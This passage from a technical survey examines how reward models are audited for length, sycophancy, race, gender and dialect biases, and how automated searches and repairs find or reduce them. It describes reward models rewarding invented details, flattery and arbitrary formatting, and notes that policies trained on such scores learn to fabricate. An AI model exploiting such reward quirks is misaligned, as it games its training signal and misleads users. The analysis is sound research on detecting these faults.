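| *One Bias After Another*, correlation within prompts | anything that goes with length among answers to one prompt | −0.06 to +0.17 |

Much of the apparent conflict between the first two rows comes from their different definitions of an unbiased model. Reber and colleagues test whether length changes the score, so an unbiased model would show an effect of zero. For Bharadwaj and colleagues, an unbiased model matches people, who pick the longer answer a third of the time. A reward model that ignored length would therefore be unbiased by the first definition but not by the second.

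The reward models' 60.1% preference for longer answers isn't far from 50%, which would be indifference. It is based on about 89 pairs with a clear human majority, which gives a standard error of around 5 points if the four models tend to make the same choices. The 26-point gap between models and people is well outside the margin of error. So the evidence for length bias comes more from people disliking the longer answers than from reward models liking them. Skew also counts only the direction of each difference, so a model that scores the longer answer slightly higher in 60% of pairs gets the same skew as one that scores it much higher just as often.

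The maths test measures whether verbosity makes a right answer score lower than a wrong one. Like a flip rate, this depends on how far apart the scores were to begin with. The Llama model may also have made mistakes while expanding the solutions, so some lower scores may reflect those mistakes rather than a penalty for length.

A correlation measured on one dataset can be misleading. For AllenAI's model, the correlation between score and length was +0.37 across RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Among 64 answers to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, it was −0.06 on average. In the maths test, verbosity lowered the same model's accuracy by 25 points. Depending on which result they used, an auditor could conclude that the model scores long answers higher, ignores length or scores long answers lower.

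Part of the difference comes from the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which affects correlations across prompts but not within them. For the same AlpacaEval answers, Fein and colleagues found that the average size of the correlation across the five reward models was 0.32 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 when they kept them separate. Differences between prompts may also explain why *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found lower scores for longer maths solutions. Harder problems need longer solutions, and the reward models may give lower scores on harder problems.

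These results support the claim by Reber and colleagues that simple comparisons exaggerate length bias. They don't rule out the bias altogether, since DeBERTa rewards length in the maths test and in both kinds of correlation, including within single prompts.

None of the three studies separates padding from added information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar distinction between how desirable a response is and how much information it contains, but for LLM judges. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) comes closer for reward models by comparing two rewrites that differ in length but match in content. A fuller test would have both a reward model and people rate three answers: a short one, the same one with padding, and a version as long as the padded one but with useful facts instead.

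### Repairs and what they inherit

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with further training. They took comparisons from the Skywork data in which neither response showed a given habit, had GPT-4o add the habit to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed. Most of the drop came from vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). Miscalibration on length fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, also within the margin of error.

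This repair inherits the rewriter's errors. GPT-4o changed only the rejected response, and only once, so the reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's wording or the headings that come with its vague answers. The test pairs might not reveal this, because GPT-4o produced them with the same kinds of instructions.

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's activations, which takes the repair beyond what a black-box auditor can do. They average the final activations for verbose answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one. When the reward model scores a new response with activations $\mathbf{h}$, they use

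$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p},$$

which removes the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along that direction. For the four newer models, the accuracy lost to verbosity shrank from between 7.5 and 25.0 points to between 3.0 and 6.4. A similar edit reduced the average loss from hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length edit. The method failed on sycophancy, where it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems.

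The length direction depends on Llama's verbose rewrites, so it may also include anything else Llama added. The hedging direction doesn't have this problem because it comes from a template.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also trains on rewrites. A language model improves or damages a response in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome then shows the reward model the same pair with an unrelated question and trains it to score the two equally, using the loss

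$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(\Delta)+\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the score difference $\Delta$ is zero. If the rewriter added headings along with accurate facts, the facts are irrelevant to the new question but the headings are still there, so this step discourages a reward for headings. It reduces the rewriter's errors, though it can't remove a preference that appears only when the response fits the question. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.1% with ordinary training to 85.5%. In a version that compares two responses directly, it rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. Training on the rewrites without any tied pairs did less well.

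*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a rewriter. The rules strip the formatting from a chosen response, shorten repetitive passages or neutralise its tone. If an edit greatly changes the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, or reverses the preference, that comparison gets less weight in training. On the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The gains on other benchmarks were smaller, down to 0.1 points on RewardBench 2 for the larger model. Training directly on the edited responses gave worse results than using them only to set the weights.

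DynaCF's rules can still introduce errors. For ordinary chat, an edited response has to share only 55% of its tokens with the original, so an edit could delete something useful, and the method would then give less weight to a good comparison.

These evaluations mainly examine how a reward model scores existing texts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the Skywork Llama reward model from the table above and subtracted points for every token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which didn't happen without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias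 without moving the problem elsewhere or overcorrecting. To test for this, they recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in responses selected by the corrected reward model or written by a policy trained on it.

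## Paired tests for race, gender and dialect

A reward model may also react to signs of a person's race, gender or background. Auditors test for this with counterfactual pairs that differ in a social signal, such as the dialect of the text or a sentence about the speaker. These audits often don't need human votes, since few people would endorse scoring legal advice higher because a woman gave it.

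### A sentence in front of the answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of the responses. Their abstract describes this as a change to the query, but the query stays the same in the experiments. The test therefore varies who seems to be giving the answer, not who is asking.

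They trained their own reward models from seven base models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data came from HH-RLHF and from four Reddit advice forums, where upvotes determined which reply counted as better. Each reward model takes the question and both answers as a single text and scores it twice, once with the answers in each order. An answer wins if the text scores higher with that answer first.

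The first measure, auto-influence, compares an answer $a$ with itself under two prefixes, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The second, cross-influence, puts the prefixes on the better and the worse answer and records how much accuracy changes:

$$\omega=\Pr(p_1{+}a \text{ beats } p_2{+}a)-\tfrac12,\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{acc}(p_1,p_2)-\mathrm{acc}(\text{no prefixes}).$$

Here are the results for Llama 2 7B trained on the legal advice forum, where accuracy without prefixes was 79%.

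| Prefixes | First one wins on identical answers | Accuracy change, first on the better answer | Accuracy change, first on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman / man | 90% | +5.8 points | −9.2 points |
| woman / none | 99% | +9.0 | −18.0 |
| black / white | 79% | +7.2 | −10.2 |
| Hispanic / white | 73% | +7.3 | −9.2 |
| black / Hispanic | 82% | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| black / none | 99% | +8.0 | −15.2 |

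The win rates make the effects look larger than they are because, like skew, they count only the direction of each difference. Between the black and Hispanic prefixes, for example, one beats the other 82% of the time, yet accuracy falls by less than 2 points whichever answer gets which prefix. Accuracy changes are better evidence of size because the prefix has to outweigh a real difference between two answers. By that standard, the gender effect is substantial. On a forum about human resources, putting the man prefix on the better answer and the woman prefix on the worse one cut the same base model's accuracy to 47%, below chance.

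The comparisons with no prefix also measure the effect of opening with any statement about yourself. A neutral opening such as "I am a reader." would have separated this from the effect of stating a race or gender. This matters for the headline averages, because two of the three comparisons in each gender average involve no prefix. For legal advice, the gender averages range from 0.36 to 0.48 across the seven base models, where the maximum is 0.5. For race, Llama 2 7B averages 0.37 over all six comparisons, but 0.28 over the three that compare one group with another.

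The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit favoured the woman prefix over the man prefix and, less consistently, black over Hispanic over white, with no prefix last. Kumar and colleagues note that this runs against the usual finding of bias towards men and white people, but they don't explain why training on Reddit votes would produce it. On HH-RLHF, no prefix and white scored about the same, followed by Hispanic and then black, and both gender prefixes scored below no prefix. The answers in that dataset are machine-written, and a chatbot that says "I am a woman" is saying something false, which makes it reasonable to penalise any prefix but doesn't justify ranking white above black.

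Before training, the base models had different preferences when asked directly which answer was better. After training on Reddit data they largely agreed, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the data.

Their remedy adds three copies of each training comparison, keeping the original label. Each copy has randomly chosen prefixes on the two answers, so the prefixes carry no information about which answer people preferred. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy became much less sensitive to prefixes, win rates between the groups moved close to 50%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less than training with gender prefixes did.

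The retrained models still clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues think this is because the models had learned to recognise superfluous text. But random prefixes don't seem to teach that, and a reward model that gives people lower scores for mentioning their gender isn't neutral.

### The same answer for a different user

In ordinary use, the policy writes the answer, and any sign of identity is more likely to be in the user's message. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested the effect of such signs on a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They used 1,737 pairs of prompts that describe someone as black or white, or as female or male, in requests where the answer shouldn't depend on race or gender, such as a request for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt,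 and the reward model scored each response with both versions of the prompt. The analysis kept only responses without gendered or racial words that would need swapping, so that the response text was the same for both versions.

Responses scored 0.24 points higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.24 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, and differences between these constants could account for both gaps in full, so the gaps alone don't establish bias. The constants have no effect on training methods like GRPO, which compare only responses to the same prompt.

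To get around this, Demir and colleagues split the responses by the prompt they were written for. Moving from the black prompt to the white one raised the scores of responses written for the white prompt by 0.331 points and those of responses written for the black prompt by 0.153. Subtracting one from the other cancels the constants and leaves 0.178 points. The same calculation for gender gives 0.291. If two responses scored equally under one prompt, these shifts would make the choice between them 54 to 46 for race or 57 to 43 for gender under the other. These effects are small, but they reach the policy because they change which response to a given prompt scores higher.

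Demir and colleagues conclude that the reward model gives higher scores to content tailored to the group in the prompt. I'd want to see a paraphrase baseline before accepting this, because a response may suit the exact wording of the prompt it was written for. If so, any rewording of the prompt would produce some advantage of this kind.

Their training experiment makes the concern more serious. They used this reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter policy that initially treated the paired prompts almost alike. Its answers became more helpful, but the answers to the two versions of a prompt became less similar, and three LLM judges rated it lower on keeping advice, tone and assumed ability the same. Penalizing differences in reward between the two sets of answers slowed this divergence but didn't stop it.

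*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) changed gendered words inside a sentence instead. Its sentence pairs came from WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, with 240 pairs for each comparison. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B did so in 65%. Of 16 dedicated reward models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six had no clear lean.

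The preference for women that Kumar and colleagues found on Reddit data isn't general. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that the direction of the gender preference is largely specific to each training run. Their evidence can't establish this, because the reward models they compared differ in base model, data and training method simultaneously. Kumar and colleagues held the data fixed and found a consistent direction.

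Even with one-word edits, the results can depend on the prompt, the grammar and the dataset. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the individual choices, and raised the Skywork model's figure from 27% to 39%. In the comparisons with gender-neutral wording, 34 of the 240 pairs also change a verb, because "she was" becomes "they were". The reward models scored those pairs differently from the rest when neutral wording was compared with female wording. ArmoRM, which showed no lean on WinoGender, preferred the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of pairs from another dataset, StereoSet, where the choice is between two continuations of a text.

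### Translating a benchmark into another dialect

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 reward models score it and White Mainstream English, the paper's term for what most people call standard American English. Some of the 17 were chat models whose training implies a score for each response.

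The dialect test used the 1,843 RewardBench items that contain no code, translated into African American Language in two steps. The first step applied ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is" from "what is my partner's PIN", and the second applied ten rules that respelled words to reflect pronunciation. The test also used 2,365 pairs from earlier work, mostly tweets in African American Language that people had rewritten in mainstream English.

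Translating the prompt and both answers into the dialect lowered accuracy for all 17 reward models, by 4 points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The reward models seem to be worse at telling good answers from bad ones in the dialect, because a uniform penalty on it would lower both answers' scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

It is less clear whether dialect itself causes the drop. One Skywork model also lost 4 points when Wu and colleagues put typos in 30% of words. The reward models and test items differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that unfamiliar spelling could account for much of the effect.

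The translation also doesn't affect both answers equally. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The good answer is a long refusal, and the translation rules change much of its grammar and spelling, such as "the" to "deh". The bad answer is "1234", which has nothing to translate. The reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English and "1234" higher after translation. It may have penalised the refusal for its dialect, or merely for its odd spellings.

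Mire and colleagues also compared each answer with its translation. On RewardBench, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On the pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These effects ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language.

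Mire and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the second dataset, which consists largely of social media posts and has no prompts, so they scored each text as a response to an empty prompt. Translation may also contribute. On RewardBench the mainstream text is the original and the dialect text is the translation, while in the human pairs it's the other way round. A reward model that gave translated text lower scores, whatever the dialect, would favour mainstream English on the first dataset and African American Language on the second. This can't fully explain the results, since six models favoured mainstream English on both, but a fair test would need originals in both varieties.

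When the prompt was in African American Language, every reward model still gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. With a mainstream prompt the range was 0.39 to 0.96, so the user's dialect made little difference. Training on such scores would push a chatbot towards answering everyone in mainstream English. Some speakers might be content with that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. Probably few, if any, would endorse less accurate scoring of what they write.

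*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including some built on Qwen3. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem, with the problem written in either standard English or African American English. Eight models showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores when the problem was in standard English were 0.43 points higher for algorithm problems, 0.08 lower for logic and 0.14 lower for planning. All effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

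These differences, like the 0.24 points in the race and gender test, are between prompts, so they might reflect only the constants. Scoring a right and a wrong answer under both versions and comparing the gaps would show whether dialect changes what the reward model prefers.

Yang also scored single tokens and found that those occurring only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", averaged higher than those occurring only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". The two sets of tokens differ in much more than dialect, so this is weak evidence of how a reward model treats a whole answer.

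### Fixed wording or natural text

The prefix test makes very few off-target changes. "I am a woman" and "I am a man" differ by one word, and the answer that follows is identical. Kumar and colleagues also added the same prefix to both answers. For Llama 2 7B on legal advice, this changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the added sentence doesn't disturb the comparison unless the two prefixes differ. The words themselves could still affect the scores, since some reward models give low scores to words for social groups even on their own.

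The test is unrealistic, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally write like this. A large effect shows that a stated identity can change a reward model's scores, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

A dialect translation is closer to how people write, but it changes many words at once. Mire and colleagues relied mainly on earlier checks of the translation rules. Three speakers of African American Language had judged each grammar rule acceptable at least 91% of the time. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated respelled social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated answer spells "upload" as "uploat", which few people would type. The ratings were also for other texts, not the long chatbot answers in RewardBench.

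Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the translations. Translation raised the average probability of African American Language from 0.06 to 0.10 for the better answers, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in the dialect. By this measure, the translations were only slightly closer to the real dialect than the originals were.

Yang checked meaning by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. Sentences translated by rules scored above 0.98 against the originals. Tweets and their human rewrites scored 0.92, compared with 0.96 for texts with some letters swapped at random and an average of 0.41 for unrelated texts. The tweet pairs, which are more natural, thus seem to differ more in meaning, though the embedding model may also be less reliable on dialect. None of these checks covers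 length or fluency.

The clean test, which adds a prefix, can't stand in for the natural one, which changes the dialect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race to three language models through names, explicit labels, earlier conversations and dialect, and measured how each signal changed the answers to thousands of requests for advice. The changes from names and labels correlated at about 0.84, but those from dialect correlated with those from the other signals at only about 0.49. In some cases, Black users appeared to get better answers when race was signalled one way and worse answers when it was signalled another. The study tested chatbots, not reward models, but its results are a good reason not to treat a prefix and a dialect as two measures of one racial bias.

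An obvious signal can also hide a bias. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test in which language models divide $10,000 among claimants, found that models nearly always split the money equally when the claimants visibly differed only in race or gender. When the claimants' situations differed too, the average gap rose from $36 to $121 for race and from $25 to $102 for gender, though some of that rise may be noise from the varied situations. Most reward models score one response at a time, without access to the other half of the pair, so they have less opportunity to detect the test. An explicit "I am black" could still prompt unusual caution.

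As a compromise, Demir and colleagues' training method uses fixed rules to swap gendered or racial words in otherwise natural text. The rules choose between "him" and "his" from the neighbouring words, and leave phrases such as "White House" alone. This avoids a rewriter's stray edits, but it can't change names or dialect. For dialect, it is probably better to have speakers write the answers in both the dialect and mainstream English, and to add a third version in mainstream English with a matching number of misspellings. If the dialect version scored no lower than the misspelled one, the penalty would be for unfamiliar spelling in general.

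## Letting language models propose the biases

An audit that starts from a list of attributes can't find a bias that isn't on the list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead use a language model that reads responses and their scores, suggests attributes that the reward model might wrongly favour, and revises its suggestions based on test results.

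### A bias as a disagreement with a judge

Wang and colleagues count an attribute $A$ as a bias if the reward model favours it and an LLM judge doesn't. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $f_1(y)$ be a rewrite that has the attribute and $f_0(y)$ a rewrite that lacks it. There are two measures:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,f_1(y))-R(x,f_0(y))\big],\qquad J(A)=\Pr\big(\text{judge prefers } f_1(y) \text{ to } f_0(y)\big).$$

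The attribute is a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below one half.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces people who would say whether they endorse the preference, since hiring them to check thousands of suggestions would be slow and expensive. But if the judge and the reward model share a bad preference, the search will discard it. This is a real possibility for flattery, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose the agreeable answer more often than people did.

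Under this definition both members of a pair are rewrites of the same response, so subtracting their scores cancels the effect of any change the rewriter makes to both, as in double rewriting. To save money, Wang and colleagues instead used the unedited response as $f_0(y)$ in their experiments, on the grounds that most responses lacked the attribute. The effects they report therefore combine the effect of the attribute with that of anything else the rewriter changed.

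The shortcut also weakens some measurements, because some original responses already had the attribute. One candidate attribute is telling users who believe in a conspiracy theory that staying vigilant is responsible scepticism, and 33% of the unedited responses already did something similar. The two versions in those pairs hardly differ in the attribute, so the measured average effect is too small.

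### How the search runs

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as debugging Python, interpreting a dream or asking whether the model is conscious. A language model turned each topic into a set of user prompts. Six language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters wrote the responses, and the reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, scored them. The search then ran separately for each topic:

1. A language model sees several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that separate the low-scoring ones from the rest. The scores it sees are reversed, so the responses that the reward model liked best look like the worst. This encourages it to look for faults in them. Merging similar suggestions leaves 64 candidates.
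2. A rewriter adds each candidate attribute to responses from a sample of 16 prompts (32 in later rounds), and the reward model scores the results. Up to 40% of the candidates drop out for having the weakest effects. The judge then compares the remaining pairs, and up to 30% drop out because the judge likes them too much.
3. The search keeps 16 candidates. It favours those that no other candidate beats on both measures at once.
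4. For each survivor, a language model sees the candidate's history and the other survivors, and writes four variations. These compete with the survivors in the next round.

The search tries 64 new attributes for the topic in each of five rounds, 320 in total, and then keeps the best ten.

If none of the 320 attributes had any effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pass about 16 of them. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on a separate test set, with rewrites from GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. An attribute had to show its effect with at least two of the three rewriters. To check this, they doubled the median of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17 (the number of candidates), and required the result to be below 0.01. The judge's preference had to pass the same test.

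### Ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics reached the final table. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. The score changes below are in reward points, and the last column shows the range across the three rewriters.

| Topic | Attribute added | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | quotation from a named official, without a source | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 8–18% |
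| AI consciousness | short explanations of terms in brackets | +2.16 | +1.47 | +1.54 | 26–39% |
| AI consciousness | claim to learn continuously | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 11–12% |
| Politics | opening that promises objective analysis | +1.16 | +1.33 | +1.32 | 36–41% |
| Politics | three spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | praise for the user's vigilance | +0.24 | +1.05 | +0.39 | 9–36% |
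| Conspiracy theories | advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | encouragement to gather evidence | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | checklist for reporting the behaviour | +2.07 | +1.77 | +0.58 | 12–33% |
| Unethical requests | mistakes that get people caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 | 21–57% |

Some of these biases are plainly faults, such as rewarding a chatbot for saying it learns from its users when it can't. Others depend on the judge's taste. Suggesting professional help to someone distressed about chemtrails may come across as condescending, or it may be sensible advice, and a panel of people might well have voted differently from Claude.

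The definition can also miss a fault. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by 0.88 to 0.96 points, whichever model did the rewriting. The judge had no preference (50%), so the attribute did not meet the definition. But few people would think those three words deserve nearly a point, which turns an even choice into about 71 to 29 under the Bradley-Terry formula. A stricter definition would require checking whether the judge favors the attribute as strongly as the reward model does.

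Many of the rewrites also share an off-target change. The original response is often a refusal of one short sentence, and the rewriter adds a second. In one printed pair, the rewriter keeps "I can't help with that." and adds advice to see a professional, which takes the response from 5 words to 18. The pairs about getting caught and about quotations from officials are similar. The reward model may just score a refusal higher when something follows it. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same refusals would test this, as paraphrases do for rewordings, but Wang and colleagues didn't include such a control.

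### Three spaces between words

The result for spacing doesn't have this problem. The proposing model probably couldn't have copied the attribute from the responses, because the measured share of unedited responses with triple spaces was 0.0%. An auditor would also be unlikely to put triple spaces on a list.

The edit changes only the spacing, and a one-line script could make it, so the three rewriters produced almost identical distributions of score changes. The judge preferred the normal spacing 98% of the time, but on political questions the reward model scored the triple-spaced version at least a point higher on average.

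Wang and colleagues then tried the same edit on all 20 topics. The score rose by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about consciousness. It fell by 2.20 points for Python questions, 2.34 for explanations of science and 3.68 for workplace emails. Eleven topics showed a clear increase, seven showed a clear decrease and two showed no clear change.

The plain average over the 20 topics is just 0.07 points, so an auditor who mixed the topics equally would conclude that the reward model ignores spacing, although it reacts strongly in almost every topic. This is a good argument for searching within narrow sets of prompts. The finding also depends on the topic, since Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces for politics but not for email.

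Nobody has explained the pattern. The largest increases are in topics where a chatbot tends to refuse or discuss its own nature, while the largest decreases are mostly in topics that call for a definite product or a correct answer. Perhaps odd spacing makes the reward model less sensitive to content, which would raise the scores of poor responses and lower those of good ones. Comparing the effect on high-scoring and low-scoring responses within a topic would test this. Wang and colleagues suggest studying the spacing bias by examining the model's internals.

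### Invented details

The attribute that a search returns may be a special case of a broader one. On questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favours unsourced quotations from officials. In one example, the user asks about a correction in the *Continental Times*. The original response declines to give information about specific articles, and the rewriter adds a denial from the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

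Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model liked invented details in general, not only quotations. Before seeing any test results for it, they wrote a new attribute by hand. They instructed the rewriter to include subtly false information about the fictitious event while preserving the length, the tone and whether the response refused or complied. The reward model's score rose by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of 0.51, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. The judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time.

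The instruction to preserve length and refusals makes this a better test than the original one for quotations, but it still can't separate the effect of falsehood from that of specificity. A reward model that can't check facts may reward any concrete detail, true or false, and made-up events have no true details to compare. Repeating the test on real events, with accurate details in one version and invented ones in the other, would show whether the reward model ignores truth in general or only fails to detect falsehoods in these cases. Either way, training on these scores rewards a policy for making things up. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps explain an earlier finding that language models become more convincing during training on human feedback.

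### What agreement among rewriters can show

Using three rewriters protects against the quirks of any one of them. The clearest example is a candidate bias from the topic of TikTok ideas: replacing short, punchy lines with long bullets or paragraphs. This change raised the score by 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini's rewrites, the largest effect in the study, but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku's and 0.99 with Grok's. The three-rewriter test rejected this candidate, which an auditor using only GPT-5-mini would have reported as a large bias.

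GPT-5-mini's rewrites gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, and Grok's gave the smallest for 12. Two possible reasons are that GPT-5-mini expresses each attribute more strongly, or that it also improves the text in other ways. Comparing a rewrite with the unedited original doesn't remove the effect of those other improvements, so if the second reason is correct, the measured effects are inflated, by different amounts for different rewriters.

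Agreement among the three rewriters doesn't rule out a bias they all share. If they all have to lengthen a five-word refusal to add the attribute, their estimates will agree because they all reflect the extra length. An attribute can also pass the test when one rewriter disagrees. Encouraging users to gather evidence passed with effects of +1.73 and +2.08 from two rewriters, although Grok's rewrites slightly lowered the score.

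Across 4,320 rewritten responses, the score changes from any two rewriters correlated only moderately, at 0.51 to 0.53. So an attribute's average effect is more reliable than the score change for a single response.

Wang and colleagues also checked the rewrites directly. GPT-5-mini graded a sample on whether only the target attribute had changed, and gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to 95% to 99% of each rewriter's outputs, including its own. In another check, a language model saw an original and its rewrite and guessed the attribute. A second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially right. This is good evidence that the attribute was the most visible change, but not that it was the only one. For example, a grader that treats an added sentence as the attribute won't lower the score for the added length.

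### What the search might miss

Testing whether the search overlooks biases requires a reward model with known biases, so Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers and using lists. They derived both the reward model's score and the judge's score from one ordinary reward model, adding $b$ to the first and subtracting $b$ from the second when a response had the attribute. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. They then checked whether the first step of the search would propose the planted attribute.

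For the "Sure" opening, it often did, even when the noise was much larger than $b$. The attribute's frequency mattered more than the noise. The proposing model did best when a fair share of the responses had the attribute and a fair share didn't, probably because it has to see both kinds to notice a difference.

Success under heavy noise may mean that the proposing model made little use of the scores. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that it doesn't strictly propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. Headers, lists and eager openings are well-known biases, and a language model trained on text about reward models could name them without looking at any data. The test therefore supports their claim that the search probably hasn't missed anything obvious and pervasive, but it is much weaker evidence that the search hasn't missed biases as odd as triple spacing. Each condition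 also had only ten trials, so the 95% interval for a success rate of 80% runs from about 49% to 94%.

If the first step can only propose what it sees, unusual biases have to come from the later rounds. Wang and colleagues tested whether those rounds help by comparing three searches that each tried 320 attributes per topic. One had five rounds with four variations per survivor, another had three rounds with eight, and the last proposed all 320 at once. They scored the results with

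$$\mathrm{DABS}=\sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1-\max_{j<i}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\big),$$

where the attributes are in descending order of $R$ and $e_i$ is a numerical representation of the description of $A_i$. The formula adds up the strengths of the biases found but discounts near-duplicates. Suppose a search finds two biases worth 2.0 and 1.5 points. If their descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, the total is $2.0+1.5\times0.2=2.3$, and if they have nothing in common, it is 3.5.

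The five-round search did best and the single-round search did worst. But each search ran only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the ranking as settled. Some of the advantage could also come from better selection rather than better ideas. An attribute that survives several rounds has been tested on several fresh samples of prompts, while the single-round search tests each attribute once and may keep more that scored well by chance.

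All these results come from synthetic prompts, the Skywork-V2 family of reward models and one judge, whose fees were the main cost. A policy may also never learn to write with triple spaces, because the reward can only reinforce text that the policy produces during training. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that it's hard to predict which behaviours will appear.

A different kind of search looks for individual failures. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to steer a policy, token by token, towards good responses that score badly and bad responses that score well. This produces examples of failures but doesn't explain them, so someone still has to work out which attribute the examples share.

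### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues' search has to be repeated for each topic. RewardExplainer, built by He and colleagues, instead trains a language model to identify which behaviours caused the difference in scores between any two responses. Once trained, the model does this without any rewriting.

In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model with 4 to 12 billion parameters learns to imitate them. A typical explanation is that the preferred response "restates the original equation before solving it". These explanations are only guesses, so at this stage the smaller model learns to make similar guesses.

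In the second stage, the smaller model proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini tests each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues then train the explainer with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce preferred outputs and less likely to produce rejected ones. They use the behaviours that passed as the preferred outputs and an equal number that failed as the rejected ones.

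### Why a behaviour has to pass both tests

Suppose a behaviour adds $\tau$ points to the score of any response that has it. Suppose also that the rewriter changes the score of everything it edits by $c$ points, whatever the instruction, perhaps because it tidies the prose. Then the two score changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}=\tau+c,\qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}}=-\tau+c.$$

The behaviour passes the first test if $\tau+c>0$, which means $\tau>-c$. It passes the second if $-\tau+c<0$, which means $\tau>c$. To pass both it needs

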